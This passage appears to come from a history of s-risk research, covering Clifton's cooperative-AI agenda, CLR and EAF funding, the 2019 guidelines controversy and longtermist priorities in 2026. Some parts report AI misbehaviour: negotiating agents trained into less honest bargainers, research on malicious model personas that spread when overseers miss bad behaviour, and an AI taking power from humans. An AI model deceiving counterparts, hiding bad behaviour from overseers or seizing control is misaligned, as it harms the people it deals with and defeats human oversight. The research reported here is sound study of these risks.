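The models were from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may need only a simple prompt. More importantly, no threatener took part. Oesterheld and colleagues tested only how the target responded to fixed texts, so it remains unknown whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate goal or redirect its threats toward it. CLR funded part of the work, and Clifton was a co-author.

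Other experiments let models bargain with each other. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer and a seller with incomplete information negotiated over goods such as a bag of rice, while another model that knew all the facts judged their honesty. Training agents to get better deals made them stronger but less honest bargainers. When the researchers trained both sides together, the outcome favoured the seller, and the two got less in total than untrained agents did. This is modest evidence against the hope that self-interested agents will learn to bargain efficiently just by practising on each other.

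Binding agreements might help, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduced a benchmark, CT-Bench, for studying them. Its agents bargain over several resources at once, so both sides can gain, and they can make enforceable contracts. Across a range of models, the agents did poorly in asymmetric settings. Both experiments studied problems that Clifton's agenda had raised in theory, though neither involved anything like a threat of mass suffering.

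### The agenda and what it left out

The agenda had six main parts, each with its own questions:

- Strategy and governance: will one AI-backed actor dominate, or will several coexist (a multipolar scenario), and which is safer?
- Credibility: how could AI systems make believable commitments?
- Peaceful bargaining: which strategies avoid destructive conflict and still appeal to rational agents?
- Current AI architectures: what can researchers learn about cooperation from existing machine-learning systems?
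- Humans in the loop: how will people behave when they oversee AI systems or bargain with them?
- Rational agency: how should agents with limited computing power decide, and should they take account of connections between their choices and outcomes that are not causal?

Clifton thought a single dominant actor looked safer at first sight, because it would have nobody to fight. But he left the question open, noting that international relations scholars have long disputed which distributions of power are most peaceful. A dominant actor without rivals could also still be cruel to the people it ruled.

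Vollmer's plans listed several topics that the organisation considered very important but that did not fit the agenda. They included hatred, sadism and other kinds of malevolence, the governance of digital minds and whether to advocate rights for them, near misses in AI alignment, genetic enhancement, and space governance. The length of the list suggests that the agenda reflected where this group could make progress more than the full range of s-risks. Vollmer called the topics "a menu for researchers to choose from" and expected to cover only a small portion of them.

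Much of the research under consideration would interest people with no special concern for s-risks. When the Effective Altruism Foundation launched its fund, a commenter asked whether its priority areas applied to AI risk in general. The person who replied agreed that they did. He was both a manager of the fund and an adviser to the Long-Term Future Fund, and the launch announcement lists only Vollmer in both roles. He was most keen to support questions specific to s-risks within those areas, but expected the research to have wider benefits. For example, work on decision theory might make mutually beneficial trade between AIs more likely, which would help to bring about the best futures as well as prevent the worst.

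The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took the same view in 2021, when *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* described making powerful AI more cooperative as valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future. This makes the work easier to recommend to people who reject suffering-focused ethics, but it also weakens the claim that the work is neglected, since others have their own reasons to fund it.

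### Where the money and the research went

The EAF Fund's top priorities were decision theory, AI alignment and fail-safe designs, AI governance, and research into what else might matter for the long-term future. Its second tier included the theory and history of conflict and extending moral concern to more kinds of beings. Only one of the two main grants in the launch announcement was about conflict or cooperation between AIs. The fund gave Kokotajlo $27,450 to stop teaching and work full-time on a dissertation about coordination between AI systems, including agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other. It gave the other grant, $26,000, to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for surveys of people's beliefs about population ethics.

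The three managers decided by majority vote, so these grants were not Vollmer's decision alone. In 2019 they gave little more than half of the minimum they had expected to give in the first year. They had warned at the launch that no senior academics could judge proposals by their expected effect on s-risks.

Larger sums went to the related field of cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can achieve joint gains. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder, and said its advice helped the field grow in 2021. According to the EA Forum, Macroscopic Ventures, where Vollmer later worked, has funded both CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but his job there doesn't show that he chose either grant.

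The foundation's ideas came partly from elsewhere. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes the foundation's work as inspired by the paper of that name, which discusses cooperation on everything from driving to pandemics. The foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), which has more than 40 authors, including Clifton and Oesterheld. Research on cooperation between AIs is less neglected than when Vollmer adopted the agenda, though the parts that deal with deliberate threats of suffering may still be neglected.

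The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has put more of its effort into malevolence. It made the subject its second focus area for 2021, after conflict, and planned to study how an AI might come to want to create suffering. Its empirical work later concentrated on measuring traits that could make conflict worse. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* changed the aim to understanding and steering how such traits arise, and added cases where an AI wants to cause suffering for reasons unrelated to conflict. A persona is a bundle of traits that tend to appear together in a language model. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) were particularly interested in how malicious personas spread from training to new situations when the people or systems overseeing the training miss bad behaviour.

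The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) announced in its *Summer Update 2026* that it would narrow this work to malevolent personas. Of its eight summer fellows, six were working on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader s-risk strategy. CLR still called safe Pareto improvements one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, and had begun testing whether models make commitments that would rule out such improvements. It had very few people to do this work, so it started a four-week online course in August 2026 partly to find more.

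## How other longtermists received the case

Vollmer's group was so small that it needed outside help, and he looked for it mainly among other longtermists. In the plans for 2020 that he wrote for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), he argued that s-risk research draws on many disciplines, and that the longtermist community already had people with varied backgrounds who understood the organisation's priorities. He thought concern for s-risks should be "a core component of longtermist EA".

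According to Vollmer, people working on existential risks and people working on s-risks had done little together before 2018, although they shared many philosophical views and both worried about AI. As a result, EAF's work got less engagement than it could have. Its staff spent about four years trying to change this by visiting other research groups and asking for feedback. In response to the feedback, they did less public moral advocacy and more research on how to reduce s-risks, and encouraged others concerned with s-risks to do the same. Vollmer added that EAF considered the research more pressing anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was a concession.

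### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

Someone who becomes convinced that the future will be bad may conclude that humanity would be better off without one, and might act on that conclusion. In guidelines first written in March 2019, Vollmer and colleagues (Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus) tried to make this less likely. They thought that people were particularly likely to do harm if they held three beliefs at once:

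- the future will probably contain more bad than good,
- one should always do whatever seems best by one's own calculations, even against common-sense morality and the values of most other people, and
- one should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

EAF already discouraged reckless solo action, but expected that some people would favour it anyway. It did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which is central to effective altruism. The remaining factor to address was pessimism about the future, which its own writing might spread. The authors concluded that they and others should promote this pessimism less.

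To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that of 10,000 readers, 20% come to expect a bad future, 2% would act alone on their own calculations and 30% take ideas very literally. If these traits are unrelated, 12 readers have all three. Halving either the number of pessimists or the number who would act alone cuts this to 6. Discouraging recklessness also does less intellectual harm, because pessimism about the future might be correct. The case for discouraging pessimism therefore depends on how much further anyone can reduce recklessness. The authors gave no estimates and knew of no case of such aggression.

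They also reasoned that an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire, and could increase suffering. It would also make s-risk researchers unwelcome in AI safety, where they hoped to do some of their most valuable work. More careful writing could lead to joint retreats with AI alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

The authors recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Researchers could still circulate more theoretical work privately. The authors asked anyone discussing the fundamental questions in public to include some of the best opposing arguments and, where appropriate, to mention that many effective altruists accept them. They also advised writers to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where their main point needs them, and to consider what their least sophisticated reader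 might conclude. The advice applied to everything from personal blogs to scholarly publications.

Vollmer and colleagues wanted authors to choose honesty over cooperation wherever the two conflicted, so nobody had to claim to be optimistic. That preference gives less protection to a philosopher who thinks the future will probably be bad and wants to say so, since leaving the claim out is not a lie.

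### What Beckstead asked of other longtermists

Nick Beckstead wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) for the other side, in response to EAF's guidelines. He was then the program officer for effective altruism at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He asked longtermists to acknowledge that the future might go badly, perhaps with great suffering, even if humanity survives, and not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. He also asked them to make it clear if their arguments assumed that future lives will be good on average, or that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist.

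Beckstead also suggested discussing ways to reduce astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI alignment designed to limit them. He bolded this suggestion because EAF especially cared about it, but recommended it only where the writer was comfortable with it and the audience might be receptive. He advised people writing foundational works on longtermism to consider asking someone like Vollmer or Gloor for comments. Like EAF, he rejected violence and told authors not to sacrifice the truth for cooperation.

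Five organisations endorsed his guidelines: 80,000 Hours (which gives career advice), the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety group) and Open Philanthropy. Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman, all prominent writers on the long-term future, endorsed them as individuals. These endorsements show that leading longtermists were willing to mention bad futures, but not that any of them thought work on s-risks should get more money than it was getting.

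### A grant and a workshop

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Spread evenly, that was about half of EAF's budget for 2020, although some of it was for grantmaking. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work, because speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to focus more on goals that people with different values share. Open Philanthropy counted the grant as support for the EA community, and was backing EAF's new direction more than the priority of s-risks.

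Two months earlier, EAF had held a two-and-a-half-day workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area called "Preventing disvalue from AI". It drew 21 AI safety and strategy researchers from organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and said the event was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing.

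EAF collected and published these ratings itself and gave no response rate. People who accept an invitation to such an event are also probably already interested. The attendance is better evidence, because researchers at leading AI labs had plenty of other uses for their time. EAF also held two smaller meetings that year, a two-day workshop in Berlin for junior researchers and a three-day one near London for a more mixed group.

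Under its new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) kept up its contacts. According to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, its staff spoke at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and several research institutes in the second half of 2020. Vollmer had left in June 2020 but joined the board in December 2021.

### Knutsson's accusation

In October 2019 Simon Knutsson, a philosophy doctoral student at Stockholm University and former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, criticized the arrangement. Knutsson (2019) saw the two sets of guidelines and the grant as a coordinated effort, largely hidden from the public, to influence which moral views people wrote about. He asked whether the money was partly meant to silence pessimists.

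Knutsson had a personal stake in this. In a forthcoming paper, he had discussed a familiar objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. The objection is that this view seems to imply that destroying the world would be right. He argued that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it seems to imply that killing everyone would be right if happier beings replaced them. In July 2019, after a journal had accepted the paper, Torges asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused and Torges dropped the matter. Vollmer later told Knutsson about a conversation with someone who was about to post a question quoting the paper on the EA Forum. Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

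Knutsson mixed quoted messages with recollections and guesses, and acknowledged that he did not have conclusive evidence for everything. His main claims about the guidelines have very different support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Beckstead wrote one set of guidelines and helped to investigate the grant | The guidelines and the grant page both name him |
| EAF expected to promote pessimism less | Knutsson quotes a message in which Torges wrote this |
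| EAF tried to influence authors it did not employ | Its guidelines cover scholarly publications, and Knutsson describes Torges's question about his paper |
| Knutsson was likely to get funding if he followed the guidelines | His account of what EAF told him |
| Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines | His impression from a conversation with an EAF manager |
| Beckstead may have used the grant to suppress rival moral views | Speculation about motives |

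Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page. According to Knutsson's (2019) summary, Torges first said that he could not share more information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Beckstead had not replied by late January 2020. None of this proves that the grant was conditional, since people may also refuse to answer a critic who has just accused them of corruption. But both organisations professed to value openness, and they could easily have denied that there was a condition if there was none.

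In the plans for 2020, Vollmer wrote that EAF expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. Together with Open Philanthropy's public worries about communication, this makes it very likely that the guidelines helped EAF get the grant. EAF would hardly have needed a secret agreement, because it could see what Open Philanthropy wanted.

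Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the only motive, because several people behind the arrangement had promoted utilitarian ideas that critics say can justify killing. Beckstead's guidelines address part of this complaint, since he asked longtermists to stress moral uncertainty and warned that naive consequentialism could lead people to cause harm. But he did not ask them to avoid claiming that the future will be good, whereas EAF asked its readers not to claim that it will be bad.

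### The reaction on the forum

A user called utilitarian01 linked to Knutsson's essay, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* (2019), on the EA Forum on 17 October. Most commenters were unimpressed. Peter Hurford thought that guidelines against encouraging people to end the world "seem very reasonable", and criticised Knutsson for making little attempt to check his claims or let the people he accused respond. An anonymous commenter defended Knutsson's complaints about one-sided reading lists, and another thought a shorter, better-researched essay on the same themes could have been valuable.

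Hurford was right to criticize the essay's methods. Knutsson did not contact people first, citing lack of time and fear for his safety, and he had to correct a claim that someone had ghostwritten part of MacAskill's book. But Hurford defended only the part of the guidelines that almost nobody objects to, the rule against inspiring mass murder. Knutsson complained that EAF also discouraged a peaceful academic claim about the value of the future, and few commenters addressed this complaint.

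### Was it a fair exchange?

EAF published the guidelines in December 2019. Vollmer admitted that EAF should have sought feedback on them more systematically and published them sooner, and that some people in its network were dissatisfied.

A commenter on the plans for 2020 gave a more careful version of the criticism, calling the exchange "a bit asymmetric as a trade". Longtermists who value happiness as much as suffering already have reason to care about astronomical suffering, so they give up little by mentioning it. Suffering-focused authors, by contrast, had to present arguments against their own moral views. The commenter could see how this might be good for s-risk research but bad for anyone who thought it important to promote suffering-focused ethics itself. One solution would be a separate organisation for each purpose.

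Someone on EAF's side, probably Vollmer, who wrote the plans, replied that the two sets of guidelines were fairly similar. Under both, authors should state their views honestly while mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to the other side. The respondent added that balanced writing would be more persuasive to effective altruists, that EAF's recent workshops and early drafts had received much more engagement than its older writing on suffering-focused ethics, and that most feedback on the guidelines had been positive. EAF could change or end the arrangement if it did not work.

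The documents partly support the commenter. Beckstead asked authors to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, and listed some of EAF's preferred readings for them to study. He did not ask them to present the best arguments for suffering-focused ethics or to mention how many people accept them. After the guidelines became public, the commenter still saw a difference but conceded that the deal might be fair anyway. They also asked whether EAF would discourage honest, civil advocacy against working on extinction risks. The reply was that such advocacy seemed fine, but that advocating voluntary human extinction was more delicate because it might inspire riskier writing.

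EAF had promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) postponed the review. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, CLR then talked to Open Philanthropy's staff and extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. CLR also wrote that it had left much of its research unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. Such caution may be sensible when the research concerns threats, but keeping the research unpublished made it harder for other longtermists to judge the work or make s-risks a core concern.

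Some outside funders were persuaded anyway. At the end of 2021, CLR expected about 1.2 million Swiss francs from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than the rest of its net assets. CLR also depended heavily on the Center for Emerging Risk Research, but that support is weaker evidence of wider acceptance because CLR advised the center.

### S-risks in longtermism by 2026

The career advice organization 80,000 Hours, which had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, included s-risks on its list of problems but did not rank them highly. As of October 2025, it rated work on them "sometimes recommended". It thought that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks and that research could be particularly important, but it knew of fewer good opportunities than in its top priority areas. It considered some suffering on a vast scale quite likely, but guessed that outcomes worse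 than extinction were much less likely than extinction.

80,000 Hours partly accepted Vollmer's case. It agreed that s-risks were neglected, but doubted that there was enough useful work for many more people to do. It also admitted that the field was too neglected for anyone to be confident about the probabilities.

Knutsson's side of the argument was also still under discussion in March 2025, when a forum user, JoA (2025), shared his article weighing extinction against s-risks during a debate week about existential priorities. Readers received the post fairly well, though it was only a link to the article.

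By then many longtermists had begun to worry less about extinction, though not mainly because of s-risks. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), Michelle Hutchinson observed that people who had once concentrated on extinction now gave more attention to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She offered three main explanations:

- AI alignment looked more promising than many had expected.
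- AI was advancing steadily, and fast enough that a few people might seize control of it before governments could adapt.
- The US government was in a worse state than she would have expected at such a time.

She also suspected less rational causes, for example that changes at OpenAI had made the pursuit of power more vivid, and that concentration of power was an easier worry to share with people who did not think about the far future.

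MacAskill gave a more philosophical reason in the comments. He argued that an AI that took power from humans would still settle space, so AI safety is mostly about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. He saw a less than 1% chance that something before 2100 would permanently prevent life from Earth from spreading to the stars. He saw a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, but thought one with predictable effects was less likely.

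MacAskill also reported a survey from a meeting on existential security in February 2026. Sixteen people ranked nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person. AI-enabled concentration of power came first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. S-risks were not a separate option, but s-risk researchers had worked on all three of the lowest-ranked areas: the wellbeing and rights of AIs, acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other) and space governance. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. The respondents may also have thought the lowest-ranked areas important, since all nine were promising.

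One commenter, Matthew Rendall, suggested that growing concern about s-risks might explain the shift. Hutchinson doubted this because longtermists had already discussed s-risks fairly widely before 2015, and because she thought the strongest arguments for taking them seriously were about AI alignment rather than humans holding power. Another commenter gave more credit to MacAskill and the research group Forethought for drawing attention to ways of improving the future other than preventing extinction.

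Hutchinson's second reason is weaker than it seems, because s-risk researchers had worried about cruel people gaining power well before the shift she describes. Althaus and Tobias Baumann published an article on long-term risks from malevolent people in early 2020, and CLR credited it with creating a new cause area for itself and others. S-risk researchers may have influenced the shift, but nobody in the discussion traced it to their work or to the 2019 guidelines.
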